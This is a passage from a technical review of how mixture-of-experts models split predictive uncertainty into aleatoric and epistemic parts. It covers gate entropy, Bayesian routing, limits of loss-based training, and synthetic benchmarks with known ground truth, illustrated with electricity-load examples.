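The result is available after one of 25 denoising steps, so a user could reject a prompt before generating the image. In an optimised version, this raised the time per image from about 3.6 to 4.5 seconds.

Fixing the starting noise is important because many different images can satisfy one prompt. The law of total variance splits the variation across experts and noise patterns into the experts' disagreement for a given pattern and the change in their average from one pattern to another. With a single pattern, only the first part remains. (The result still depends on which pattern was drawn.)

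This removes much of the aleatoric variation, but perhaps not all of it. The photographic and anime experts can turn the same noise into two different pictures that both match the prompt, in which case their disagreement reflects style. Berry and colleagues therefore repeated the English test with four closely related versions of Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose image generator. Disagreement was still informative, so style differences probably don't fully explain the result.

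Berry and colleagues sorted the results for 40,000 English prompts into quarters by uncertainty and used a separate model, CLIP, to score how well the images matched their prompts. From lowest to highest uncertainty, the average scores were 31.58, 31.55, 31.41 and 31.22. The scores fall as uncertainty rises, as expected, but the total drop is only about 1%. Berry and colleagues describe the gap between the last two quarters as a very large effect, with a standardised size of 1.18. That figure is the gap divided by a spread of about 0.16, which seems far too small for individual prompts and is more likely to be a spread of averages.

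Berry and colleagues also translated 10,000 of the prompts into Finnish and scored the images against the English originals. The average CLIP score fell from 31.4 to 16.4, so the model had clearly failed to interpret most of the prompts. Average uncertainty rose from 0.37 to 0.48. As a detector of Finnish prompts, disagreement scored 0.739, compared with 0.543 for gate entropy and 0.571 for DECU, an earlier method that requires extra training. These results support the epistemic interpretation better than the English ones do, because translation keeps the request nearly the same and mainly changes how familiar it is to the model.

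The word "pizza", which is the same in both languages, provides a finer test. Of the Finnish prompts that contained it, 47% were in the lowest quarter of uncertainty, compared with 22% of the English ones. The model also often drew better-matched images for these Finnish prompts.

Across 25 languages, with 1,000 prompts for each of the 23 new ones, the correlation between average uncertainty and average CLIP score was −0.79. With a different measure of image quality, it was −0.73. Both correlations are computed from 25 pairs of averages, so they indicate how well disagreement ranks languages but are weak evidence about individual prompts.

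Shorter prompts tended to have higher uncertainty, which fits the epistemic interpretation less well. In Finnish, the average length fell from 55 characters in the least uncertain quarter of prompts to 48 in the most uncertain quarter. A shorter prompt usually leaves more unspecified, so some of the measured disagreement may come from ambiguity. Berry and colleagues consider length a minor factor.

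They show in an appendix that the variance among samples from a posterior estimates epistemic uncertainty, but they note that the experts are not such samples and offer the argument only as motivation. The limits they list include the extra memory for the separate branches and the need for experts that differ in ways relevant to the task. The method also does not split uncertainty about the finished image into epistemic and aleatoric parts, because it measures disagreement only in the model's internal representation.

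### What gate entropy leaves out

Gate entropy takes almost no extra computation, since every mixture already computes the gate weights, but it has mostly been a weak signal of uncertainty. In Pavlitska and colleagues' A2D2 tests, gate entropy was almost the same for familiar and ambiguous scenes. In Berry and colleagues' English test, image quality did not fall steadily as gate entropy rose.

The comparison in *EMoE* is a weak test of gate entropy in general, though, because its gate was untrained. The gate sets the weights by comparing the prompt with written descriptions of each expert's strengths and weaknesses. Trained gates do somewhat better. In *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, a master's thesis at Imperial College London, Li (2025) fine-tuned a language model on elementary science questions and tested whether its uncertainty was higher on medical ones. Gate entropy scored 0.679, while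 the entropy of the model's final output scored 0.762.

Researchers do not even agree on which kind of uncertainty the gate's weights represent. *Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure* labels their concentration a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, while Li's later work with Wicker lists gate entropy among signals of epistemic uncertainty. Neither label follows from the calculation, which ignores what the experts output. The electricity example makes this clear:

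| Gate weights | Forecasts (GW) | Gate entropy | Between-expert term (GW²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 42 and 42 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 38 and 48 | 0.69 | 25 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 38 and 48 | 0.06 | 1 |

In the first row, gate entropy is at its maximum, but the experts all give the same forecast. In the third row, gate entropy is close to zero even though their forecasts are 10 GW apart.

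Equal routing weights can also mean two things. The router may have learned that an equal blend of experts is best for this input, or it may be unclear which expert should get most of the weight. We cannot tell which is the case from a single set of weights.

### Distributions over the router's scores

Bayesian routing is meant to distinguish them by replacing each fixed score with a distribution. Li compared several versions on Granite, a 3-billion-parameter IBM model with 40 experts per layer, eight of which run for each token. Li and Wicker (2026) extended the work to two more models in *Variational Routing*, partly because ordinary routing is brittle. When Li added a little noise to the inputs of Granite's most sensitive layers, only about six of the eight chosen experts stayed the same on average.

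Their most elaborate version freezes the original model and adds a small network to each of ten layers. For each token, this network outputs a correction to the scores and a covariance matrix, which describes how much the scores vary and how they vary together. The router draws 35 sets of scores, converts each into weights with the softmax function, averages the weights and picks the experts with the highest averages. The sum of the scores' variances serves as a measure of uncertainty.

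Li and Wicker fine-tuned each model on the elementary science questions and tested detection on four other question sets, two on school science, one on medicine and one on law. The table gives average AUROC scores.

| Model | Gate entropy, ordinary router | Gate entropy, Bayesian router | Score variance, Bayesian router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 0.652 | 0.659 | 0.749 |
| Qwen | 0.677 | 0.687 | 0.773 |
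| DeepSeek | 0.637 | 0.646 | 0.733 |

The score variance is clearly more informative than gate entropy on average, mostly because of its advantage in medicine and law. On the easier set of school science questions, it did slightly worse than gate entropy from the same router in all three models.

Li and Wicker conclude that the router's variance is a better signal than "standard predictive entropy", but this holds only against some baselines. In Li's medical test, the router's score variance reached 0.844, compared with 0.762 for the ordinary model's output entropy and 0.853 for the output entropy of the model with the Bayesian router. A user who has already installed the Bayesian router may therefore gain nothing from measuring its variance.

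Another version learns a temperature, a number that divides all the scores and makes the weights more even when it is high. The temperature itself scored 0.512 on the medical test, barely above chance. Li's explanation is that training drove it to low values for every input. The gate entropy from this router is harder to assess. Li reports 0.683 and the later paper reports 0.834 for the same model and test, although their figures agree for the other routers they both tested.

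Bayesian routing also improved calibration. On the elementary science questions, Granite's calibration error fell from 0.252 to 0.015 with almost no loss of accuracy. On medical questions, with separate fine-tuning, the error fell from 0.183 to 0.022, but accuracy dropped from 55.0% to 49.4%.

Uncertainty about the weights affects a forecast only where the experts differ. Suppose there are two experts with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, and the first expert's weight $w$ is itself uncertain, with average $\bar w$. The between-expert term then splits again:

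$$\bar w(1-\bar w)(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2=\underbrace{\mathbb E[w(1-w)]\,(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}_{\text{disagreement at given weights}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(w)\,(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}_{\text{uncertainty about the weights}}.$$

Suppose two experts forecast 38 and 48 GW. If the weight on the first is certainly 0.5, their disagreement contributes a variance of 25 GW² and uncertainty about the weight contributes 0. If the weight is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, the contributions are 9 and 16 GW². If both experts forecast 42 GW, both contributions are zero, however uncertain the weight. Li and Wicker's routers do not compute how uncertainty about the weights affects the output. They average the sampled weights before choosing experts, because running a different set of experts for each sample would lose the reduction in computation that sparse gating provides.

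It is also doubtful that their score variance is epistemic, because it can be high when the choice of expert hardly matters. Training combines the ordinary task loss with a penalty that is lowest when the scores keep their original means and have a variance of 1. The task loss pushes a variance below 1 only where random changes to the scores make the answers worse. If all the experts were identical, changing the scores would not affect the answers, so the variances would stay at 1 even with unlimited data.

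Li and Wicker's equations separate uncertainty about a given token's scores from uncertainty about the model's parameters given the data. This version of the router models the first and keeps the original parameters fixed. It draws new scores for every token, much as a mixture trained with the mixture likelihood picks a new expert for every outcome, so more data need not remove the variation. A simpler version, which randomly switches off parts of the router, is closer to Bayesian uncertainty about parameters. Its score variance averaged 0.717 on Granite, compared with 0.749 for the more elaborate version.

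All of these tests used multiple-choice questions and models with at most about 16 billion parameters. The covariance matrix for Granite's 40 experts has 820 separate entries per layer for each token. With Kimi K3's 896 experts, it would have about 402,000, so the most elaborate version would probably need a simpler matrix to work at that scale. Li and Wicker describe concurrent work that places distributions over the experts' own parameters rather than the routing. That requires more computing resources, but it accounts for what the experts have failed to learn, which routing uncertainty does not.

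## Why ordinary data cannot reveal the true split

A load-forecasting data set pairs each day's inputs with that day's load. It doesn't record the noise variance or what the model has failed to learn, so anyone checking a split has to infer both from the observed loads. Those loads constrain the sum of the two parts much more tightly than either part.

### Different experts, same forecast

The inputs for a day hardly ever recur exactly, so there is usually only one outcome per input. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) points out that one outcome is not enough to estimate a probability. Learning therefore relies on the assumption that similar inputs have similar outcomes. Even if this assumption worked perfectly and a forecaster learned the exact distribution of outcomes for every input, the split would still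 be undetermined.

For example, a mixture of two equally weighted experts puts the chance that the grid needs emergency capacity tomorrow at 50% if both experts predict 0.5, or if one predicts 0 and the other predicts 1. The entropy split attributes all of the uncertainty to noise in the first case and to ignorance in the second. But both mixtures give each outcome a probability of 0.5, so they give any record of 1,000 such days the same probability, $0.5^{1000}$. No score computed from the combined forecasts and the outcomes can favour one mixture over the other. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, has a Bayesian version of this example, in which a learner who is certain that a coin is fair and one who considers every bias equally likely both forecast heads with probability 1/2.

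The same thing happens with variances. Suppose the outcome is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. One expert can represent this distribution alone, with a variance of 1/12. Two equally weighted experts can also represent it, one covering each half. Each then has a variance of 1/48, and since their means are 1/4 and 3/4, the between-expert variance is 1/16. With $k$ equally weighted experts covering equal slices, the between-expert share of the total variance is $1-1/k^2$.

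| Experts | Within experts | Between experts | "Epistemic" share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/12 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1/48 | 1/16 | 75% |
| 10 | 1/1200 | 33/400 | 99% |

The distribution is identical in all three rows, and so is its fit to any data.

Bergna, Depeweg and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *Decoupled PFNs*, prove a similar result for Gaussian forecasts. A forecast with variance $s^2$ could be the sum of an uncertain signal with variance $a$ and independent noise with variance $s^2-a$, for any $a$ between 0 and $s^2$. A variance of 4 GW² might be 1 GW² of ignorance and 3 GW² of noise, or the reverse. This holds even if the forecast distribution is exactly right. The proof covers networks that learn to forecast by training on many synthetic data sets, but the argument applies to any model trained only to predict outcomes.

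Mixtures of finitely many Gaussians are an important exception. Only one set of distinct components and weights produces a given distribution of this kind, apart from the order of the components. (This doesn't cover the Gaussian example above, because a signal that can take any value amounts to infinitely many components.) With enough data, the gap between Gaussian experts is therefore not arbitrary, but the amount needed can be large. For example, a single expert with a forecast of 40 GW and a variance of 1 GW² is very similar to two equally weighted experts at 39.5 and 40.5 GW, each with a variance of 0.75 GW². A quarter of the pair's variance is between experts, yet telling the two models apart reliably would take thousands of outcomes for the same input.

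Even if the components can be identified, their spread does not necessarily measure epistemic uncertainty. In the factory example, where the clusters are at +1 and −1 GW, the between-expert term stays at 1 no matter how much data we collect.

Assumptions about how different inputs are related can narrow the possibilities. For example, two evenings might have almost the same weather but loads of 34 and 36 GW. This difference suggests considerable noise if the average load changes slowly with the weather, but there may be no noise if the average changes fast. The accuracy of the noise estimate therefore depends on the assumption about how fast the average changes, which is hardest to check where data are sparse.

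### Noise depends on the inputs

For a forecaster who cannot see a coin under a cup, the probability of heads is 0.5 and the entropy is 0.693 nats, no matter how many earlier coins are on record. If a sensor under the cup reports the correct side 90% of the time, the entropy falls to 0.325 nats, and with a perfect sensor it is zero. The entropy changes only because the forecaster has different inputs, since the coin is the same in each case.

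Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), writing about engineering in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory (aleatoric) otherwise. The label therefore depends on the modeller's options as well as on the world. In a passage that Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote, they write that the two concepts are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis".

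Hüllermeier and Waegeman add that extra inputs generally reduce aleatoric uncertainty and increase epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs is harder to fit. This is at most a tendency, since adding the schedule in the factory example reduces both. Without the schedule, the noise variance is 1.01, and an average over ten random days has an error variance of about 0.1. With the schedule, the noise variance is 0.01. The model must then learn two averages from about five days each, but the error variance of each is only about 0.002. An irrelevant input, such as whether the date is an even number, would leave the noise variance at 1.01 and double the error variance from about 0.1 to about 0.2.

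*Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) applies the argument to chatbots. If a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, the answer depends on the country. The uncertainty seems aleatoric because nothing in the question settles which country the user means, but it also seems epistemic because a follow-up question would remove it. With tabular data, one can reply that the noise changes because a new column creates a new problem. This reply is less convincing for a chatbot, whose input is a string of text both before and after the follow-up question.

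Some noise may not depend on the inputs in this way. Haußmann and colleagues contrast a die roll, which is predictable in principle from enough microscopic detail, with radioactive decay, which standard quantum mechanics treats as random by physical law. Electricity demand is surely closer to the die, so its noise is irreducible only relative to the measurements a forecaster has.

One reasonable convention is to fix the inputs first. *JUCAL* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the uncertainty that would remain even if we knew the outcome distribution for those inputs perfectly, and accepts that measuring extra features can reduce it. On this definition, the noise has a definite value once we choose the inputs and the population of days.

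Researchers disagree about whether the split should also depend on the choice of model class. Suppose the true curve is $y=x^2$, the noise variance is 0.01, inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the model can only draw straight lines. The best line is flat, and its average squared error is 0.099, of which 0.089 comes from the missing curvature. Kirchhof and colleagues describe one school that would call all 0.099 aleatoric, because no amount of data would reduce it within the chosen class. Another school would count only 0.01 as aleatoric, because a better class would remove the rest. The second definition seems more useful to a grid operator, who might otherwise give up on an error that a curved model would fix. But applying it requires knowing the best possible model's error, which the data do not reveal either.

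### Ignorance depends on the learner

Fixing the inputs gives the noise a true value, but not the epistemic uncertainty. Two learners watch a coin land heads in seven of ten tosses. One starts with no preference among the possible biases. The other knows the mint's record and starts as if it had seen 50 heads and 50 tails. By the usual Bayesian calculation, the first estimates the probability of heads at 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.13, and the second at 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Both calculations are correct. The ten tosses cannot determine which standard deviation is right, because the difference comes entirely from what the learners assumed beforehand.

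The same is true without any noise. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a learner that must classify points as inside or outside an unknown rectangle. The labelled points determine the class of two out of three new points if the learner assumes that the rectangle's sides are parallel to the axes, but of none if the rectangle may also be tilted. Bengs and colleagues conclude that there is no "ground truth" for epistemic uncertainty, because it is not a property of the data or of the process that generated them.

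Researchers commonly use one of two targets for epistemic uncertainty. Posterior spread is the variation among the functions that remain plausible given the data. Excess error is the amount by which the model's expected error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) show how each can go wrong in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*.

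In a heatwave with a true average load of 45 GW, a model that is too rigid might forecast 40 GW, with almost no variation among the functions it can represent. Its posterior spread is close to zero, but its excess squared error is 25 GW². A flexible model with no heatwave data might have plausible forecasts ranging from 39 to 51 GW and happen to predict 45 GW. Its excess error is zero, although its data could not have shown that the forecast was right. Most people would want a measure of epistemic uncertainty to be high for the second model, so excess error is a poor target there. Posterior spread is a poor target for the first model because it misses the forecast's error. Wizgall and colleagues combine the two in a measure called posterior risk, which requires a known distribution over the true functions.

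Ordinary outcomes do not reveal excess error, because squared prediction errors also include the noise. A learner can compute posterior spread, at least in simple cases, but the result is only as reliable as the prior, which a few outcomes do little to test.

### What a loss can reward

Perhaps a loss could train a model to output its epistemic uncertainty, much as the Gaussian loss trains it to output a variance. The model would output a distribution $Q$ over possible probabilities $\theta$, as each expert in MoDEX does, and training would minimise a loss that depends on $Q$ and the observed label. The equivalent works for ordinary probabilities because squared error and log loss are proper, meaning that no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true probability. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman asked in two papers whether any loss for $Q$ has an equivalent property.

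In the 2022 paper, Bengs and colleagues consider independent tosses of a coin with a fixed probability of heads. They require that, as the number of tosses grows, the reported uncertainty falls on average and $Q$ converges to certainty about the true probability. They then examine two kinds of loss from earlier work.

The first kind averages an ordinary loss over $Q$. With squared error, and with $y$ equal to 1 for heads and 0 for tails, this gives

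$$\mathbb E_{\theta\sim Q}\big[(y-\theta)^2\big]=(y-\bar\theta)^2+\operatorname{Var}_Q(\theta),$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the average of $\theta$ under $Q$. The second term penalises any spread in $Q$. A report split equally between 0.3 and 0.7 costs 0.04 more than a report of exactly 0.5, whichever way the coin lands. The lowest loss therefore always belongs to a $Q$ that is certain of a single value, after three tosses as much as after three million. Bengs and colleagues prove that this kind of loss fails whenever the ordinary loss is convex, which includes log loss.

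The weighted-sum loss for a mixture has the same form. For classification, the gate's weights and the experts' predictions form a $Q$ with one possible value per expert. The loss therefore penalises disagreement at every training input, however much data there is. Disagreement that remains after training can still be a useful signal, as it is in deep ensembles, but the loss does not reward the right amount of it. The mixture likelihood depends only on the combined forecast, so it is the same for the two mixtures that forecast a 50% chance of an emergency.

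The second kind of loss adds a penalty for departing from a uniform $Q$, multiplied by a setting $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is too small, the best report is still complete certainty, but if it is too large, the report never becomes certain, no matter how many tosses are observed. The theorems leave open whether some values in between would work, though Bengs and colleagues argue that tighter bounds would narrow this range.

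They also simulated a fair coin, measuring the reported uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 9.97:

| $\lambda$ | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 4.87 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 9.62 | 6.43 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 8.19 | 4.87 |

After ten tosses, the choice of $\lambda$ can produce anything from complete certainty to almost complete ignorance. The simulation is weaker evidence on the effect of more data, because the values in the last three rows depend almost entirely on the number of tosses divided by $\lambda$, as they would if the penalty applied once to the whole data set. In the theorems, the penalty applies to every toss, so extra tosses would not reduce the reported uncertainty once the frequency of heads had settled.

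The same problem arises with any loss, not just these two kinds. A learner who is certain that the coin is fair and one who is split equally between $\theta=0$ and $\theta=1$ both expect heads half the time, so any given report $Q$ has the same expected loss for both. Since their honest reports differ, an honest report cannot be the uniquely best choice for each learner.

*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) extends the negative result to two broad classes of loss, for both classification and regression. One class contains reasonably smooth losses that are always lower for the report that gives the observed label a higher average probability. As stated in the January 2023 version, this part of the classification theorem seems too strong, because with two possible labels the loss $(1-\bar p(y))^2$, where $\bar p(y)$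 is that average probability, belongs to the class and is still proper. But this loss does not depend on the spread of $Q$, so it gives no incentive to report ignorance honestly.

These results apply to losses that depend only on the report and an observed label. Bengs and colleagues explain that judging $Q$ properly would require a sample of true probabilities, which cannot exist when each input has one fixed outcome distribution. They conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian and start from a prior. The results therefore count against expecting a network to learn an accurate measure of its epistemic uncertainty from labels alone, but not against an exact posterior, whose spread comes from both the prior and the data.

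### Abandon, redefine or keep the distinction

Kirchhof and colleagues consider the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty too limited for chatbots. They list seven schools of thought whose definitions conflict, and cite experiments in which estimates of the two had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 across a wide range of methods. They would rather start from a task, such as deciding when a model should decline to answer, and use whichever measures help. A chatbot could also ask for missing information or explain which answers are possible and why. But they accept that the two terms remain useful in training, particularly for choosing which data to label, if researchers define the terms and say what they are using them for.

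The correlations are good evidence that the estimates often fail to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. They are weaker evidence against the distinction itself, since two faulty estimates can be strongly correlated even if they are supposed to measure different things.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, want to replace the distinction with one based on decisions. They define uncertainty as the loss that a decision-maker expects from the action that looks best under the current forecast. If the loss is squared error, this is the variance; if it is log loss, it is the entropy. They then ask how much the uncertainty would fall with new data. If $p_n$ is the forecast after $n$ cases, $p_\infty$ is the forecast after unlimited further data, and $h$ is the uncertainty, then

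$$h[p_n]=\underbrace{h[p_n]-\mathbb E\big[h[p_\infty]\big]}_{\text{reducible}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[h[p_\infty]\big]}_{\text{irreducible}}.$$

The expected reduction in uncertainty is an average over the data that would actually arrive, so the split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the loss, the learning method and the plan for collecting data. Since nobody has unlimited data, Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating the reduction from a finite amount. For example, a heatwave forecast might have a variance of 21 GW². A trial with large customers on hot days might be expected to reduce it to 6 GW², which would make 15 GW² reducible. Data from ten more Octobers might be expected to leave the variance at 21 GW², in which case none of it would be reducible under that plan.

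This definition fits the operator's actual choice well, and the operator can run the trial and see how far the variance falls. But before the trial, the operator has to simulate the new data with the current model, which may be wrong about heatwaves. The model's variance can also fall without its error falling. Bickford Smith and colleagues keep the two separate and insist on evaluating against outside data.

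They also find that a measure can be useful without being accurate. They treat mutual information as an estimate of how much a model's entropy will eventually fall. This estimate was often poor when data were scarce, even in very simple problems with exact Bayesian calculations. In other experiments, total entropy was generally the closer estimate, yet choosing new training cases by mutual information gave more accurate models. They suggest this is because mutual information tracks how much the next observation would reveal about the model's parameters, which matters more than the eventual fall in entropy when choosing one case at a time.

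Engineers have mostly kept the distinction and tried to state their assumptions. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (2026) takes the example of wind loads on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its statistics from historical records, so their description of the randomness is uncertain and improves with more data. A single number for the noise leaves out that uncertainty. The within-expert term in a mixture has the same problem, because it is an estimate with no indication of its own error.

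Keeping the distinction in this qualified form seems reasonable, because the split is meaningful even though ordinary data cannot reveal it. The variance of the load for a given set of inputs is as real as its average, even if each set of inputs occurs only once. A prior and a data set together determine a posterior, even if nobody can compute it for a large network. Once a researcher has specified the inputs, the prior and the class of models, the statement that 58% of a forecast's variance is epistemic is either true or false, but checking it takes information that the usual pairs of inputs and outcomes lack. Bergna and colleagues say that their result does not rule out identifying the split from further assumptions, from structure that ties signal and noise together across inputs, or from direct supervision. They use direct supervision themselves, by training on synthetic data whose generator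 records the noise-free value and the noise variance for every case.

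## Synthetic data with a known answer

Researchers who write a simulator decide how its outcomes arise, so they can calculate the true split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty if they specify enough. The aleatoric part requires only a noise law, which gives the distribution of outcomes around their average for every input. The epistemic part also requires a training sample and a prior over functions, which gives how probable each function is before any data are seen. The prior and the sample determine the reference posterior, which gives how probable each function is given the data.

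The two candidate load curves from earlier rise by 0.5 and 1 GW per degree above 30°C and are 3.85 GW apart at 37.7°C. If a simulator picks one of them with equal probability and the training sample contains no days above 30°C, the true epistemic variance at 37.7°C is (3.85/2)², or about 3.7 GW². A simulator with a single fixed function has no true epistemic variance, because it does not define which other functions were possible. Many synthetic tests use a single function, so they can check a model's noise estimate but not its epistemic uncertainty.

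### Missing data, heavy noise and two functions

Choi and colleagues ran tests of this kind when they proposed the aleatoric and epistemic labels for mixture density networks. Their network had ten components and predicted the height of a wavy surface from two coordinates. In one test, they removed all the training data from a quarter of the input range. In another, they kept those data but added noise drawn evenly from between −2 and 2. In the third, the outcomes came from two functions, $f$ and $-f$, with no noise. Their summary of the results was:

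| Test | Within components ("aleatoric") | Between components ("epistemic") |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy noise | High | High or low |
| Missing data | High | High |
| Two functions | Low | High |

With heavy noise, the within-component term rose in the noisy region, as it should. With missing data, both terms were high in the empty region, even though the surface was no noisier there, but the between-component term marked the region better. Kendall and Gal's method, which runs one network many times, barely detected the missing data with either of its terms. These two tests support using the between-component term to detect missing data, but they also show that the within-component term responds to more than noise.

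The third test is evidence against the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic". Each input has two valid outcomes, as in the factory example, so the spread between them is aleatoric. The "aleatoric" term was low almost everywhere, while the "epistemic" term grew with the gap between the functions. Choi and colleagues suggest that this happened because the data are harder to fit where the gap is large. But they also report that the network had modelled both functions accurately, so it had little left to learn.

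All three results are qualitative. The added noise has a variance of 4/3, but the summary reports only whether the estimates were high or low. For the missing data, there was no correct value to compare with. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, made the empty region stand out more clearly, but without a correct value the test can't show which strength is right.

The between-component term was still useful. In a driving simulator based on recorded motorway traffic, a car steered by the mixture density network collided in 7.55% of runs. When Choi and colleagues switched to a cautious rule-based controller whenever the between-component term was high, there were no collisions. Using the within-component term as the trigger also prevented collisions, but the car then hardly ever changed lanes.

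### More data or better inputs

Chen and Yu (2026), in *Decomposing and Assessing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Wind Power Forecasting*, compared noise estimates with exact values. Before turning to real turbines, they generated data from

$$Y=X\sin X+XZ+\varepsilon,$$

where $Z$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3. The forecaster always has $X$, sometimes has $Z$ and never has $\varepsilon$. Without $Z$, the product $XZ$ is part of the noise, so the true variance at $X=x$ is $0.09x^2+0.09$. With $Z$, the forecaster can work out $XZ$, and only 0.09 is left. At $x=10$ the two values are 9.09 and 0.09.

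The simulation can therefore separate the effect of more training cases from the effect of an extra input. More training cases should only bring the noise estimate closer to the true noise, while an extra input lowers the true noise.

Chen and Yu compared three ways of representing uncertainty about the model. Bayes by Backprop learns a distribution over the network's weights, MC-DropConnect switches off random connections at prediction time, and a deep ensemble combines five networks. All three use the variance formula with equal weights. The table gives averages over inputs from 0 to 10 when the forecaster has only $X$. The true noise variance averages 3.09.

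| Method | Training cases | Average predicted variance ("aleatoric") | Disagreement ("epistemic") | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop | 100 | 11.10 | 0.44 | 8.88 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 1,000 | 3.27 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| MC-DropConnect | 100 | 3.50 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| MC-DropConnect | 1,000 | 3.62 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Deep ensemble | 100 | 3.33 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Deep ensemble | 1,000 | 3.19 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

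The first row clearly shows the variance absorbing the model's own error. With 100 cases, the sampled networks all underestimated the last peak of the curve, so they agreed on a wrong answer. Their disagreement (0.44) was the lowest of the three methods, but the squared error of their average prediction (8.88) was about 20 times as large. If each network's variance had absorbed all of its error, the average variance would have been 3.09 + 8.88 + 0.44 = 12.4, fairly close to the observed 11.1.

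Adding $Z$ lowered every method's noise estimate on all five simulated data sets. With 500 training cases, the ensemble's estimate fell from 3.32 to 0.089, almost exactly the true value of 0.09. The Bayes by Backprop estimate fell only to 0.24, and the MC-DropConnect estimate to 0.53, nearly six times the true value.

The loss mattered at least as much as the method, so these comparisons don't show that ensembles are simply better at this. Bayes by Backprop used the ordinary Gaussian loss, while the other two methods used versions of Seitzer and colleagues' $\beta$-NLL. When Chen and Yu trained all three with the ordinary loss on 500 cases, the ensemble's noise estimates were the worst, with a typical error of 3.70 against 1.53 for Bayes by Backprop and 1.40 for MC-DropConnect. With $\beta=0.5$, the ensemble's error fell to 0.60, the lowest of the three.

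Between 10 and 15, beyond the training range, the true curve turned upwards while all three methods predicted a continued fall. Their disagreement rose, but near the next peak it was smaller than the squared error of the average forecast. The 90% intervals contained only 30% to 35% of outcomes.

Raising $\beta$ from 0.5 to 1 doubled the ensemble's disagreement, from 0.048 to 0.096, and hardly affected its forecasting score. The simulation cannot show whether either figure is correct, because its generator has only one function, $x\sin x$.

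### Posterior risk

One could define the true epistemic uncertainty as the squared error of the predicted mean, which the simulation supplies. Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules*, call this the excess risk and define it for a range of losses. But this error can be zero by chance even where there are no data.

Wizgall and colleagues avoid this by averaging over every function that the data leave plausible. Their posterior risk is the expected loss of the model's actual forecast when the true function is a random draw from the reference posterior. For squared error, it takes two steps to split it into parts. Let $a$ be the forecast for some input and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance there. If the true function's value is $f$, the expected squared error is $\sigma^2+(f-a)^2$. If $f$ has mean $m$ and variance $v$ under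 the reference posterior, then $(f-a)^2$ averages to $v+(m-a)^2$. The posterior risk is therefore

$$R=\underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{v}_{\text{posterior variance}}+\underbrace{(a-m)^2}_{\text{deployment gap}},$$

and the last two parts together are the epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose the noise variance in a heatwave is 1 GW², the plausible average loads have a mean of 45 GW and a variance of 9 GW², and the model forecasts 42 GW. The three parts are then 1, 9 and (45 − 42)² = 9 GW², and the last two add up to an epistemic uncertainty of 18 GW². If the experts in a mixture all forecast about 42 GW, their disagreement is close to zero and reflects neither epistemic part. A perfect Bayesian learner would forecast 45 GW and have no deployment gap. With unlimited data the posterior variance disappears, and the remaining epistemic uncertainty is the excess risk.

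A simpler test sets the model's posterior by hand. Fishkov and colleagues spread the predicted means evenly between −1 and 1 and set the predicted variances between 1 and 2. When they raised all the variances by 1, the variance of the means stayed at 1/3, as it should, while some epistemic measures based on other losses fell. This result supports the variance formula, but it does not test whether a trained model's means have the right spread.

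### The benchmark

Wizgall and colleagues built their benchmark from 13 tables of real data, on subjects such as wine, concrete and bicycle hire. They kept the inputs, discarded the outcomes and generated new ones:

1. Draw a true function from a prior.
2. Add Gaussian noise whose variance is a known function of the inputs.
3. Give each method a training sample of inputs and noisy outcomes.
4. Update the same prior on the same sample, and store 1,000 functions from the resulting reference posterior.
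5. Compare each method's two estimates with the known noise and the stored functions.

They repeated this for three families of prior. Gaussian processes give nearby inputs correlated values, sums of 200 decision trees produce functions with sudden jumps, and small neural networks produce smooth ones. The noise was constant, rose steadily in one direction, was high in two separate regions, or jumped at a boundary. The training inputs either covered the whole range or left out the fifth of the data farthest from the centre. Repeating each combination ten times gave 3,120 tasks.

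The reference posteriors seem reliable, because their 90% intervals contained the true function about 90% of the time for all three families. However, they treat the noise variance as known, while the methods had to estimate it from the data. A method's uncertainty could therefore be justifiably higher than the reference's.

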